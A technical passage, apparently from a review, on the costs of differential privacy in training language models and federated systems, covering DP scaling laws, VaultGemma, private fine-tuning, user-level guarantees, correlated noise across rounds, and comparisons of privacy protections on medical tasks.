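Larger batches use each person's data more often, so the same privacy guarantee requires a higher noise multiplier. Eventually the multiplier grows as fast as the batch, and the ratio of noise to batch size stops falling. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that puts this point at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T), where N is the number of people in the dataset and T is the number of steps. For 10 million people, ε = 1 and 9,600 steps, the rule gives about 102,000; the best batch size they found for this case was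 78,000. Under the same rule, the largest useful batch grows tenfold with ten times as many people, but only about threefold with a tenfold increase in ε.

Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, tested a small image model and a language model with 30 million parameters, and found that the best batch size was 10 to 100 times larger with differential privacy than without it. A private version of the newer Muon optimizer did best on images at almost every batch size. On language, Muon did best only with small batches, and the older Adam optimizer did better near the best batch size. Switching optimizers did not remove the need for large batches.

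### How McKenna and colleagues measured the trade-off

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and a drop of 0.7 means the model gives the correct word about twice the probability. Without differential privacy, a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

To find the equivalent for private training, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words. They trained for up to 128,000 steps on batches of 1,024 texts, each 512 tokens long. They tested 18 noise-batch ratios, from 1/64 down to about 1/8,400,000, and also trained without noise. For the noisy runs, they tried three learning rates.

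Testing every combination of batch size, dataset size and ε would have taken far too much computing power. The researchers instead assumed that these affect the loss mainly through the noise-batch ratio. A run with 1,024 texts per batch can then stand in for one with 500,000, provided the average gradient has the same amount of noise. They fitted the results in four stages:

1. They recorded the loss every 100 steps and smoothed it with a rolling average over ten measurements.
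2. They adjusted the values so that the loss never rose with more steps and never fell with more noise.
3. They extended each curve beyond 128,000 steps with the formula E + A/T^α, where T is the number of steps and E, A and α are fitted constants.
4. They filled the gaps between the tested model sizes, step counts and noise levels by linear interpolation on a logarithmic scale.

They then listed the combinations of model size M, batch size B and number of steps T that were possible with a given amount of computation. Training takes about 6 × M × B × S × T operations, where S is the number of tokens per text. For each combination, they calculated the noise-batch ratio with privacy software and estimated the loss from the fitted results.

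The central assumption is only approximately true. For the smallest model at a fixed noise-batch ratio, the loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 texts and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. McKenna and colleagues could not explain why smaller batches did better. The loss changed little between batches of 2,048 and 8,192, so the predictions for large batches may be only slightly too optimistic.

### Smaller models, more data

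The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² operations, McKenna and colleagues' best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. A smaller model has less total noise and leaves more computing power for larger batches. For ε between 1 and 10, the best settings typically used 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection, this ratio behaved more as it did at ε = 1 than without noise.

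Following the rules for non-private training can waste most of the computing power. With data from 10 million people and 10¹⁹ operations, those rules lead to roughly a 335-million-parameter model and batches of 1,295 texts. This model performed very poorly at most privacy budgets. McKenna and colleagues' settings matched the best of three fixed configurations with a fifth of the computation. Compared with the 335-million-parameter model alone, they could need less than a hundredth of the computation. The often-quoted 5- to 100-fold saving therefore depends heavily on how bad the original settings were.

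More computing power can also stop helping altogether. These are some of the points at which McKenna and colleagues predict that the loss levels off:

| People in the dataset | ε | Operations | Lowest loss | Parameters | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.62 | 19 million | 23,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million | 78,000 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million | 220,000 |
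| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 130 million | 220,000 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 |

Training on data from ten times as many people lowered the loss about as much as raising ε 16-fold. For example, 100 million people at ε = 4 gave the same loss as 10 million at ε = 64, a privacy budget too loose to guarantee much privacy. Organisations that want a better private model may therefore gain more from recruiting participants than from buying more processors.

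The highest figures are less certain. In six of the 20 combinations that McKenna and colleagues list, the loss levels off at about 10²³ operations and 330 million parameters, although the amount of data and the privacy budget vary widely. This may reflect the limits of their experiments rather than a real ceiling. Elsewhere they suggest that with data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and the same amount of computation, the best model would have a billion parameters.

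### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma in 2025 with a refined version of these scaling laws, which predicted its final loss to within 1%. The guarantee of ε = 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training ran for 100,000 steps, so with an average batch of 517,989 sequences, the total amount of text processed was

**517,989 × 100,000 × 1,024 ≈ 53 trillion tokens**

The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, so VaultGemma processed each sequence about four times on average. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the non-private Gemma 3 1B was trained on 2 trillion tokens. VaultGemma therefore needed about 27 times as much training computation as Gemma 3 1B, not counting clipping or the larger "teacher" model that helped train Gemma 3.

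VaultGemma's huge batches kept the noise small. Its noise-batch ratio was about 1.2 in a million, so the length of the noise vector across a billion parameters was about 4% of the clipping limit. With the same noise multiplier and batches of 1,000, it would have been 19 times the limit. The rule of thumb N√(ε/T) gives a largest useful batch of about 57 million sequences, so computing power probably limited the batch size long before the data did.

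*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-c (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-e (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
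| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most in general knowledge, where it scores 29 points lower. On the harder science questions, it does little better than guessing, which would score about 25%.

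Google's researchers conclude that privately trained models now perform about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That conclusion is somewhat generous, since VaultGemma trails the six-year-old GPT-2 on three of the six benchmarks reported for both. However, GPT-2's score on the harder science questions is suspiciously high, because it exceeds even Gemma 3's.

Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, which used a newer training recipe and was trained partly to match another model's predictions. Training the same model on the same data with and without differential privacy would measure its effect more cleanly.

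The researchers tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact copies, and no near-copies with up to 10% of the text changed. Every non-private Gemma model showed some memorisation, including Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's dataset and older recipe.

The guarantee protects individual sequences, not people or whole documents. A document that fills ten sequences has a combined ε of up to 20. Some documents could also appear in the training data up to seven times, and the privacy calculation treats each copy as separate. Google's researchers say the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences.

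No larger model of this kind seems to have come out in 2026. In the June talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of differential privacy at production scale.

### Starting from a public model

Developers can avoid much of the loss by starting with a model already trained on public text and applying differential privacy only while fine-tuning it on private data. The model has already learned the language, so it needs to learn less from the private data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for instance, describes fine-tuning a code-completion model on private code this way.

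Privately fine-tuned models can still classify text accurately, as in Ullah and colleagues' test on news articles. Learning new facts is harder.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using LoRA adapters. The training data included 231 science articles and 124 AI articles that appeared on Wikipedia after GPT-J's own training data ended, along with 20,000 others. The model then wrote articles from their titles, and another language model checked what percentage of its claims the original articles supported. The researchers ran the same test on VaultGemma and several non-private models without fine-tuning them:

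| Model | Science articles | AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 32.9 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without privacy | 56.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 53.6 | 33.8 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 53.5 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 39.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 39.1 | 27.7 |

Private fine-tuning lowered the scores by 2.5 to 6.1 points, while VaultGemma scored 8.7 to 10.9 points lower than Gemma 3. But ordinary fine-tuning had raised GPT-J's scores by only 4 to 5 points, so differential privacy removed more than 60% of that gain on science articles and at least 80% on AI articles. It did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had learned before fine-tuning.

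Human reviewers found a larger effect. They checked 30 AI articles from each of two GPT-J versions, one fine-tuned without privacy and the other at ε = 16. Among the more accurate articles, the sources supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The sample is small, but the reviewers' results deserve some weight because the automatic checker often disagreed with them.

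The private models often predicted the text of the test articles better than the non-private model did, even though they wrote less accurate articles. Scaling laws measure only how well a model predicts text, so they might not reflect this kind of loss in accuracy.

The benefit of larger batches is also less clear in fine-tuning, where developers often make a fixed number of passes over a small dataset. With 50,000 images and eight passes, batches of 500 allow 800 steps, but batches of 50,000 allow only eight. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) recommends comparing the noise that builds up over the whole run, while keeping enough steps for the model to learn.

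### Is public data really public?

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The public model may already have memorised personal details from the web, and fine-tuning does not erase them. Google's researchers warn that calling the resulting model "private" can give a false sense of security, especially if anyone can download and probe it. McKenna and colleagues add that developers often collect web data without people's explicit consent.

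Supporters of private fine-tuning can reply that its guarantee still covers the data that most needs protecting. Hospital records are not normally on the web, so a hospital that fine-tunes a public model with differential privacy can limit what the fine-tuned model reveals about its patients. Sinha describes the same narrower goal of protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction.

This reply holds only if the private data was not in the public model's training set. If it was, the guarantee no longer covers everything the model learned from that data, and the test results may look better than they should. Ramesh and colleagues used GPT-J partly because its training data is public, which let them choose articles that were not in it.

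Developers who also need to protect the pretraining data can start from VaultGemma. Google's *vaultgemma 1b* model card recommends it for fine-tuning on health or financial data when the base model must not carry risks from its own training data. But a stronger public model seems better for most hospitals, because protecting VaultGemma's pretraining text, which was already on the web, lowered the model's quality a lot.

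### Who loses most

Differential privacy tends to reduce model quality more on rare cases than on common ones. Suppose a batch has 990 examples of a common pattern, each with a gradient of length 1, and ten of a rare pattern. The model handles the rare pattern badly, so each of those ten gradients has length 10. If they all point the same way, they contribute 0.1 to the average gradient. Clipping at 1 reduces this to 0.01, while the common pattern can still contribute up to 0.99. With a noise multiplier of 10, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the rare pattern's entire contribution after clipping.

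Ramesh and colleagues tested how differential privacy affects a model's ability to learn facts, using invented ones such as the capitals of fictional places. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes and repeated some facts more often than others. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. The facts made up only 580 sentences per pass, so these thresholds probably overstate the problem for large datasets, where bigger batches can average out more of the noise.

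Ramesh and colleagues found that the private models spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, and often produce false statements rather than omitting what they failed to learn. In a medical summary, a false statement could be worse than an omission.

The same mechanism can affect groups of people who are rare in the data. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov raised this concern in a 2019 paper, which Ramesh and colleagues cite. A hospital model could be accurate on average but inaccurate for patients with unusual conditions, so hospitals should check its accuracy for each group separately.

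## Differential privacy across many participants

The noise added for differential privacy is averaged over the participants in each training round, so it harms model quality less when more of them take part. Noise that would make a model trained by three hospitals useless can have little effect on a keyboard model trained by thousands of phones per round. The effect also depends on who adds the noise and on whether the guarantee covers one record or all of a participant's data.

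### One record or one person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of text. Chua, Huang and colleagues point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) that guarantees of this kind protect people unequally, because they weaken for anyone who contributes several records. In the public Enron email dataset they used, the median sender wrote two of the training emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. If the guarantee for one email is ε = 1, the simplest rule for groups of records gives someone with k emails a guarantee of ε = k. The median sender therefore gets ε = 2, while the most prolific gets ε = 5,049, which is effectively no protection.

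User-level differential privacy instead compares two datasets that differ in all of one person's data. One method, group privacy, keeps at most k records per person and adds enough noise to hide any k records at once. Another, user-wise DP-SGD, draws a random batch of people, averages the gradients of some of each person's records, and clips each person's average.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) on the emails with LoRA adapters. The table shows perplexity under group privacy; lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 30 equally likely next tokens.

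| Emails kept per person | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.7 | 32.0 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 30.9 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 19.5 |

Without privacy, more emails always improved the model, but at ε = 1 and ε = 3, going from five to ten made it worse because the extra noise outweighed the benefit of the extra text. In tests of which records to pick, user-wise DP-SGD did better than group privacy at ε = 1 (perplexity of 34.0 against 35.0) and worse at ε = 8 (29.9 against 28.2). The loss in quality was much smaller on a set of book summaries, where protecting whole books at ε = 8 raised perplexity from 25.6 to 27.0.

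Federated systems usually clip each client's whole update. *DP-LAC* (2026) describes this approach, called DP-FedAvg, as the standard algorithm. It protects everything one person contributes when the clients are phones, but if the clients are hospitals, it hides whether an entire hospital took part, which is far more protection than most patients need.

### Three places to add the noise

Suppose n clients each send an update clipped to length C. To hide one client, each number in the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of zC, where z is the noise multiplier. The error in the average depends on who adds this noise:

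- **Central:** A trusted server adds it once. Dividing the sum by n leaves an error of zC/n in each number of the average.
- **Local:** Clients don't trust the server, so each adds the full zC to its own update. Variances of independent noise add up, so the noise in the sum is zC√n, and the error in the average is zC/√n.
- **Distributed:** Each client adds only zC/√n and uses secure aggregation to hide its update. The n small variances add up to the variance of central noise, so the error is again zC/n.

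| Clients | Local | Central or distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 zC | 0.01 zC |
| 10,000 | 0.01 zC | 0.0001 zC |

Local noise therefore needs n² clients to match central noise with n. A local system would need 42 million phones to match a central cohort of 6,500. The gap can be up to twice as large because local guarantees usually have to hide the difference between any two possible updates, which can be 2C apart.

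Distributed noise depends on clients staying to the end. If a tenth of them drop out, the total noise loses a tenth of its variance, and the privacy loss ρ rises by 11%. If half drop out, ρ doubles. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) states that the server can add the missing noise before sharing the result, but this does not protect clients from the server itself. Clients that collude with the server weaken the guarantee in the same way, since they can reveal the noise they added. Having every client add a little extra noise can compensate for both dropout and collusion.

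### How many clients are enough

For a model with d parameters and central or distributed noise, the total length of the noise in the average update is about

**z × √d / n**

in units of the clipping limit C. The average update itself can never be longer than 1 in these units.

With three clients, 11.7 million parameters and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the averaged update is about 1,140 times the clipping limit. No model could learn from such an average, which is consistent with the collapse of PrivacyBench's three-client run on a model of this size. Daly and colleagues trained a keyboard model with 6,500 clients per round and a noise multiplier of 5.16. With those settings and 10 million parameters, the largest size they have trained, the noise is about 2.5 times the limit.

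This formula covers only one round. Over many rounds, the noise partly cancels, so a model can still learn when the noise is 2.5 times the limit. Correlated noise, explained below, changes the total much more.

A second disadvantage of small groups is that every member takes part in every round. Suppose the three clients want a total privacy loss of ρ = 0.232 over 100 rounds, the budget that Daly and colleagues set for 5,000 clients. With independent noise, they would need a multiplier of 14.7, which would make the noise about 16,700 times the limit.

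Three hospitals can train a far better model if the privacy guarantee covers each patient rather than each hospital. Suppose each hospital clips the gradients of 1,000 patients per round and adds its own noise with a multiplier of 1. The average then covers 3,000 people, and the combined noise is about twice the clipping limit for one patient's gradient. A patient with records at two of the hospitals would get a weaker guarantee.

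Even a thousand phones per round may be too few for a strict guarantee. Kairouz and colleagues trained a next-word model of 4.05 million parameters with 1,000 clients per round. With a noise multiplier of 0.07, the model reached their target accuracy of about 25.2%, and by the formula above the noise was only 0.14 times the limit. But even a larger multiplier of 0.3 gave an ε of around 234, so 0.07 gives practically no privacy guarantee. Reaching an ε of about 10 took a multiplier of 0.5, which makes the noise as large as the limit.

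### When clients' data differ

Averaging also weakens the signal if clients' updates point in different directions. If 6,500 updates of length C pointed in unrelated directions, their average would be only about 0.012 C long, while the noise would stay the same. Real updates partly align, or training would not work, but the more clients' data differ, the larger the cohort needs to be.

The tests by Kairouz and colleagues include this effect because they used datasets that are naturally divided by person, with handwriting grouped by writer and questions and answers grouped by Stack Overflow user. The handwriting dataset has only 3,400 writers, and each round used 100 of them, which is a large enough share to make a small ε hard to reach.

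*FedMentor* (2025) reports a much more favourable result, with quality close to that of non-private training. It fine-tuned language models on three English social-media datasets about mental health, treating each as one client with its own privacy budget. With only three clients, noise strong enough to hide a whole client would have overwhelmed the updates, even for small LoRA adapters, so the guarantee is probably much weaker than client-level privacy. The study did not add up the privacy loss over its rounds or test any attacks, so the ε corresponding to its reported quality is unknown.

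### Noise for modular sums

Secure aggregation adds whole numbers modulo some limit, but Gaussian noise has endless decimals. Distributed noise therefore has to come in whole steps. In the method of Kairouz and colleagues, each client:

1. clips its update and multiplies it by a random rotation that all clients share, which spreads large values evenly over all the numbers;
2. rounds each number up or down at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise, and tries again if the rounded update is too long;
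3. adds noise from a discrete Gaussian, a bell curve that takes only whole values;
4. sends the result through secure aggregation, after which the server reverses the rotation.

Rounding loses precision and also increases an update's length as a vector. In an update with a million numbers, most are close to zero, and randomly rounding them to 0 or ±1 adds length that takes more noise to hide. More noise requires a wider range of values, which makes the rounding steps even coarser when the number of bits is fixed.

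The formulas from Kairouz and colleagues show how quickly this gets out of hand. The table assumes 100 clients, 1.05 million parameters, a noise multiplier of 1 and a range of four standard deviations on each side:

| Bits per number | Step size | Extra noise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00012 C | 0.2% |
| 14 | 0.0005 C | 3% |
| 13 | 0.0011 C | 16% |
| 12 | – | No amount is enough |

The experimental results are consistent with this. With 16 bits, the error in estimating an average was nearly the same as with ordinary central noise. With 12 bits, a tag-prediction model with 5 million parameters failed to converge at every privacy budget except the loosest, ε = 15. Cutting bits is therefore a poor way to save bandwidth beyond a certain point, though a 16-bit update is still half the size of one with ordinary 32-bit numbers.

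The sum of discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, which complicates the privacy calculation. The difference is negligible if each client's noise spans a few steps, but it can matter when very many clients each add very little noise. Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, avoid the problem by using Skellam noise, the difference between two random counts drawn from a Poisson distribution. The sum of Skellam noise from many clients is exactly Skellam noise, and standard software can generate it. With enough bits, it matched Gaussian noise in averages over as many as 10,000 clients. I would choose it mainly for simplicity, because the two kinds of noise perform almost identically at fine step sizes.

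### Correlating the noise across rounds

DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from random sampling, which a federated server usually can't provide, because phones take part only when they are available and the server knows which ones it contacted. DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) doesn't need random sampling. It adds noise in each round that cancels part of the noise from earlier rounds.

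Cancellation helps because a model's parameters depend on the running sum of all updates. Suppose training lasts two rounds and each adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The running sums then have noise variances of 1 and 2. If the second round instead adds fresh noise minus half of the first round's noise, half of the first noise remains in the second sum, so its variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. However, the second round now also reveals some information about the first round's noise. To keep the same level of privacy, all the noise needs 1.25 times the variance. This raises the first sum's variance from 1 to 1.25, but the second sum's variance is still lower than with independent noise, at 1.56 instead of 2.

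Early versions of DP-FTRL used a binary tree. The server adds noise to each round's update, to the sum of each pair of rounds, to the sum of each group of four, and so on. The sum of the first seven rounds combines three noisy values (rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7) instead of seven. With 4,096 rounds, each update appears in 13 noisy values, so each value needs √13 times the usual noise. A running sum combines at most 12 of these values, so its noise is at most √(13 × 12) ≈ 12.5 times the usual noise for one round, compared with 64 times when each round gets independent noise.

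Newer versions use matrix factorisation, which Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, explain in detail. Let G hold the updates and A be the matrix that turns them into running sums. Designers split A into a product BC and release

**B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ**

where Z is independent noise. The columns of C determine how much noise privacy requires, and the rows of B determine how much of it ends up in each running sum. DP-SGD with independent noise is the special case in which C changes nothing. A computer can search for the split with the least total error.

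In a 40-step example from Pillutla and colleagues, replacing independent noise with correlated noise at the same privacy guarantee raised the error in single gradients from 1.10 to 1.70 but cut the error in the running sums from 6.02 to 2.34. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) proves an advantage for linear regression, while the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

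A general matrix can require the noise from every earlier round. For 5,000 rounds and 10 million parameters, storing it would take 200 GB. Practical designs restrict the matrices to avoid this:

- **Banded matrix factorisation (BandMF)** limits C to a band of entries near its diagonal, so that an update stops affecting the encoded values after a set number of rounds.
- **The banded inverse square root** from *Back to Square Roots* (2025) instead limits the inverse of C, so that each round reuses only the last few noise vectors. It matched or beat the alternatives in accuracy when the number of rounds was large.
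- **Buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) matrices** summarise all past noise in a few buffers, each as large as the model.

The best matrix also depends on the learning rate. *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025) found that designing the matrix for a falling learning rate helps more when each client takes part more often.

### How often each client takes part

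Without random sampling, the guarantee depends on the most rounds any one client joins (the maximum number of participations, k) and the smallest gap between two of those rounds (the minimum separation, b). If a system cycles evenly through its clients, b is about the number of clients divided by the cohort size, and k is the number of rounds divided by b, rounded up.

Far-apart participations add up like separate releases, so the noise required for k of them grows with √k. Participations close together require more noise. In the two-round example, the first update enters the encoded values with weights of 1 and 0.5. A client that joins both rounds has total weights of 1 and 1.5, whose squares sum to 3.25. For two widely separated participations, the sum is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The noise scales with the square root of the sum, so joining consecutive rounds requires √(3.25/2.5) ≈ 1.14 times as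 much noise, or 14% more.

Daly and colleagues compared Google's older system, in which phones joined when they were available, with its newer one, which collects encrypted uploads first and then schedules them evenly. Both columns are for an English keyboard model with 5,000 rounds, 6,500 clients per round and the same privacy budget:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum participations | 8 | 3 |
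| Minimum separation, in rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Going from three participations to eight accounts for a factor of √(8/3), or 1.63, which would raise 5.16 to 8.4. The remaining 13% presumably comes from the shorter separation and the older system's preset matrix, since the newer system computes its matrix for the actual schedule.

The newer system had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,820 rounds before anyone had to take part again, so three participations cover about 5,460 rounds. One more round would require a fourth participation, which would raise the noise throughout training by about 15%. Daly and colleagues recommend stopping just before another participation is needed. They also calculate that, for the same total number of client contributions, fewer rounds with larger cohorts give a better signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the cohort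 and halving the rounds leaves the number of participations, k, unchanged but spreads the noise over twice as many clients. The gain is limited because each extra client in a round speeds up learning less than the one before.

Systems that rely on phones' availability can't know the separation in advance. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) found that BandMF is the best known choice when designers estimate the separation correctly, but BLT can do better if their estimate is off by more than a factor of two.

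Over 5,000 rounds, correlated noise builds up far less than independent noise. With three participations and the same privacy budget, independent noise would need a multiplier of only 2.5, but it would build up to about 180 times the clipping limit in each number of the final sum. Correlated noise needs a multiplier of 5.16, but a rough calculation using the square-root factorisation suggests it builds up to only about 10 times the limit.

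The three hospitals would gain nothing in their final model. A hospital that joins all T rounds can shift the final sum by T times the limit, so even publishing that sum alone would require noise proportional to T. With independent noise, the total is already proportional to T, because each round needs √T times as much noise and summing T rounds multiplies it by another √T.

Random sampling and correlated noise can also work together. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via $b$-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) develops a sampling method that spaces out each client's participations and still reduces the noise required. Google's newer system cannot yet reduce its noise this way because its operator can see which uploads each round uses. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding which uploads are used by shuffling them or by fetching more than each round needs.

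### Correlated noise without a trusted server

Distributed noise and correlated noise are hard to combine. In ordinary secure aggregation, clients add fresh noise and then leave, but DP-FTRL has to subtract parts of the same noise many rounds later. A server that stored this noise in readable form could remove it from the sums.

In *Secure Stateful Aggregation*, Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues let the server store encrypted sums of updates and noise. Each cohort of clients jointly decrypts only the combination needed for the current round and passes shares of the secret key to the next cohort. They calculate that, for training that lasts 1,000 rounds, encrypting 10 million 16-bit numbers increases the upload from 20 MB to 35 MB with 1,000 clients and to 53 MB with 10 million clients. For vectors of only 1,000 numbers, encryption increases the size by a factor of 8 to 20. The server must choose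 each cohort two rounds ahead, which is awkward when phones join and leave, and the security proof covers only clients that follow the protocol.

In *DMM* (2024), clients instead pass on secret shares of the gradients and noise themselves. Google's newer system is simpler and adds noise centrally, inside trusted hardware.

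## Several protections measured on the same task

The fairest way to compare protections is to run them on the same model, data and machines. Few teams have done this, and most of their tests have only three or four clients. Models trained with secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption were about as good as those trained without protection. Differential privacy made models worse, and in one case useless. The results for training time are much less consistent. Some protected runs finished sooner than unprotected ones, while one took more than 20 times as long, but the protections did not cause much of this variation.

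### PrivacyBench

Besides the brain scans, Obiefuna and colleagues used a second task in PrivacyBench, sorting photographs of skin lesions into eight types. The two image models were ResNet18 and a larger vision transformer, ViT-Base. The researchers split the images very unevenly among the three clients, so one client could hold most of the examples of a given disease. Training ran for five rounds, each with 10 or 15 passes over the local data.

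Each cell gives the training time in minutes and the accuracy:

| Training | ResNet18, brain | ViT, brain | ResNet18, skin | ViT, skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 9.8 (98%) | 43.5 (99%) | 40.9 (83%) | 149.7 (88%) |
| Pooled data with DP | 8.4 (57%) | 18.2 (50%) | 44.9 (62%) | 59.7 (59%) |
| Federated | 11.4 (98%) | 40.1 (96%) | 39.2 (81%) | 138.8 (87%) |
| Federated with secure aggregation | 17.5 (98%) | 40.4 (96%) | 41.8 (81%) | 141.3 (86%) |
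| Federated with DP, noise added by the server | 235.6 (13%) | 42.0 (25%) | 375.7 (18%) | 42.0 (1%) |

Training with secure aggregation took 1.53 times as long as plain federated training in the first column and 1.01 to 1.07 times as long in the others. An increase of a few per cent is therefore the better estimate for three clients. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

With DP, the model's accuracy on the brain scans was 13%, which is worse than guessing. Its other scores suggest that it gave every image the same label and had probably learned nothing. Its predictions had no correlation with the true stages, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.03. A model that gives every image the same label would get these scores if 13% of the images had that label. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.13/1.13 = 0.23 on that label and zero on the rest, which averages to 0.03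 when each label is weighted by its share of the images.

Training time with DP is just as hard to interpret. Obiefuna and colleagues tried several ways of adding the noise, and three of them ended at 13% on this task. Those three took 14,137, 8,917 and 211 seconds, and the shortest was less than a third of the time for plain federated training. Early stopping would explain why some runs with DP were shorter than runs without it. It doesn't explain the longest run, because the published log lists five rounds for both that run and plain training, and adding noise to the model's 11.7 million parameters five times should take only seconds.

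Some of the published figures also contain errors. The paper gives plain federated training an overhead factor of 1.4, but its times of 11.4 and 9.8 minutes give 1.16. For secure aggregation it gives 1.6, while the times give 1.79. Both printed factors match the ratios of energy use. The factor of 24 for DP matches the times, but it compares federated training with DP to training on pooled data. Compared with plain federated training, the factor is 21. The two ViT runs with DP are both listed at 2,522.5 seconds, although plain training took more than three times as long on the skin images as on the brain scans, so at least one of the two DP times is probably a copying mistake.

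Obiefuna and colleagues conclude that federated learning and DP are fundamentally incompatible, but their results suggest that the main problem was too much noise. DP cut ResNet18's accuracy from 98% to 57% even on pooled data, with no federation. With their batch size of 32 and noise multiplier of 1, the noise in each step is about 107 times as long as the clipping limit. With three clients and noise that hides a whole client, it is about 1,140 times the limit, as calculated earlier. Uneven data can't be the main cause, since federated training without DP reached 98% on the same split. Google has trained keyboard models with both federated learning and DP, using 6,500 phones per round.

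The privacy guarantee also looks weaker than the stated ε of 0.5 or 1. If the server adds noise with a multiplier of 1 in each of five rounds, with all three clients taking part every time, ε is about 12 at the same δ. A correctly set budget of 1 would have required more noise. The tests therefore show that a model of this size cannot be trained with three clients while hiding a whole client's data. They provide no evidence about large cohorts, or about hospitals that protect individual patients' data.

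### A cardiovascular model across four sites

Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, compared DP and HE over real network connections. They predicted whether people would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years, using national Swedish records on 660,427 people and ten predictors. They divided the records among four clients by county. Two clients and the server shared a virtual machine with 32 threads of a Xeon Platinum 8380. The Uppsala client ran on a Google Cloud machine and the Stockholm client on an Azure one, each with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory.

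The researchers used two tiny models, a neural network with 66 parameters and a logistic regression with 11. Each federated run had 250 rounds, with 20 passes over the local data per round. The researchers tested DP and HE separately and left combining them for later work. In the table, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a person who later falls ill above one who does not, and "cases found" is the share of future patients that the model flagged.

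| Training | Network: time | AUC | Cases found | Regression: time | AUC | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 7 s | 0.672 | 16.6% | 2.5 s | 0.670 | 20.5% |
| Federated | 10.5 h | 0.680 | 18.4% | 19.7 min | 0.663 | 20.4% |
| Federated with DP | 17.4 h | 0.657 | 7.9% | 19.2 min | 0.623 | 1.8% |
| Federated with HE | 17.7 h | 0.686 | 19.0% | 18.6 min | 0.664 | 20.5% |

For the neural network, DP multiplied training time by 1.66 and HE by 1.69. For the regression, both protected runs were slightly faster than the plain one, by 2% and 5%. Neither protection can speed up training, so differences of about 5% between these runs are probably due to chance.

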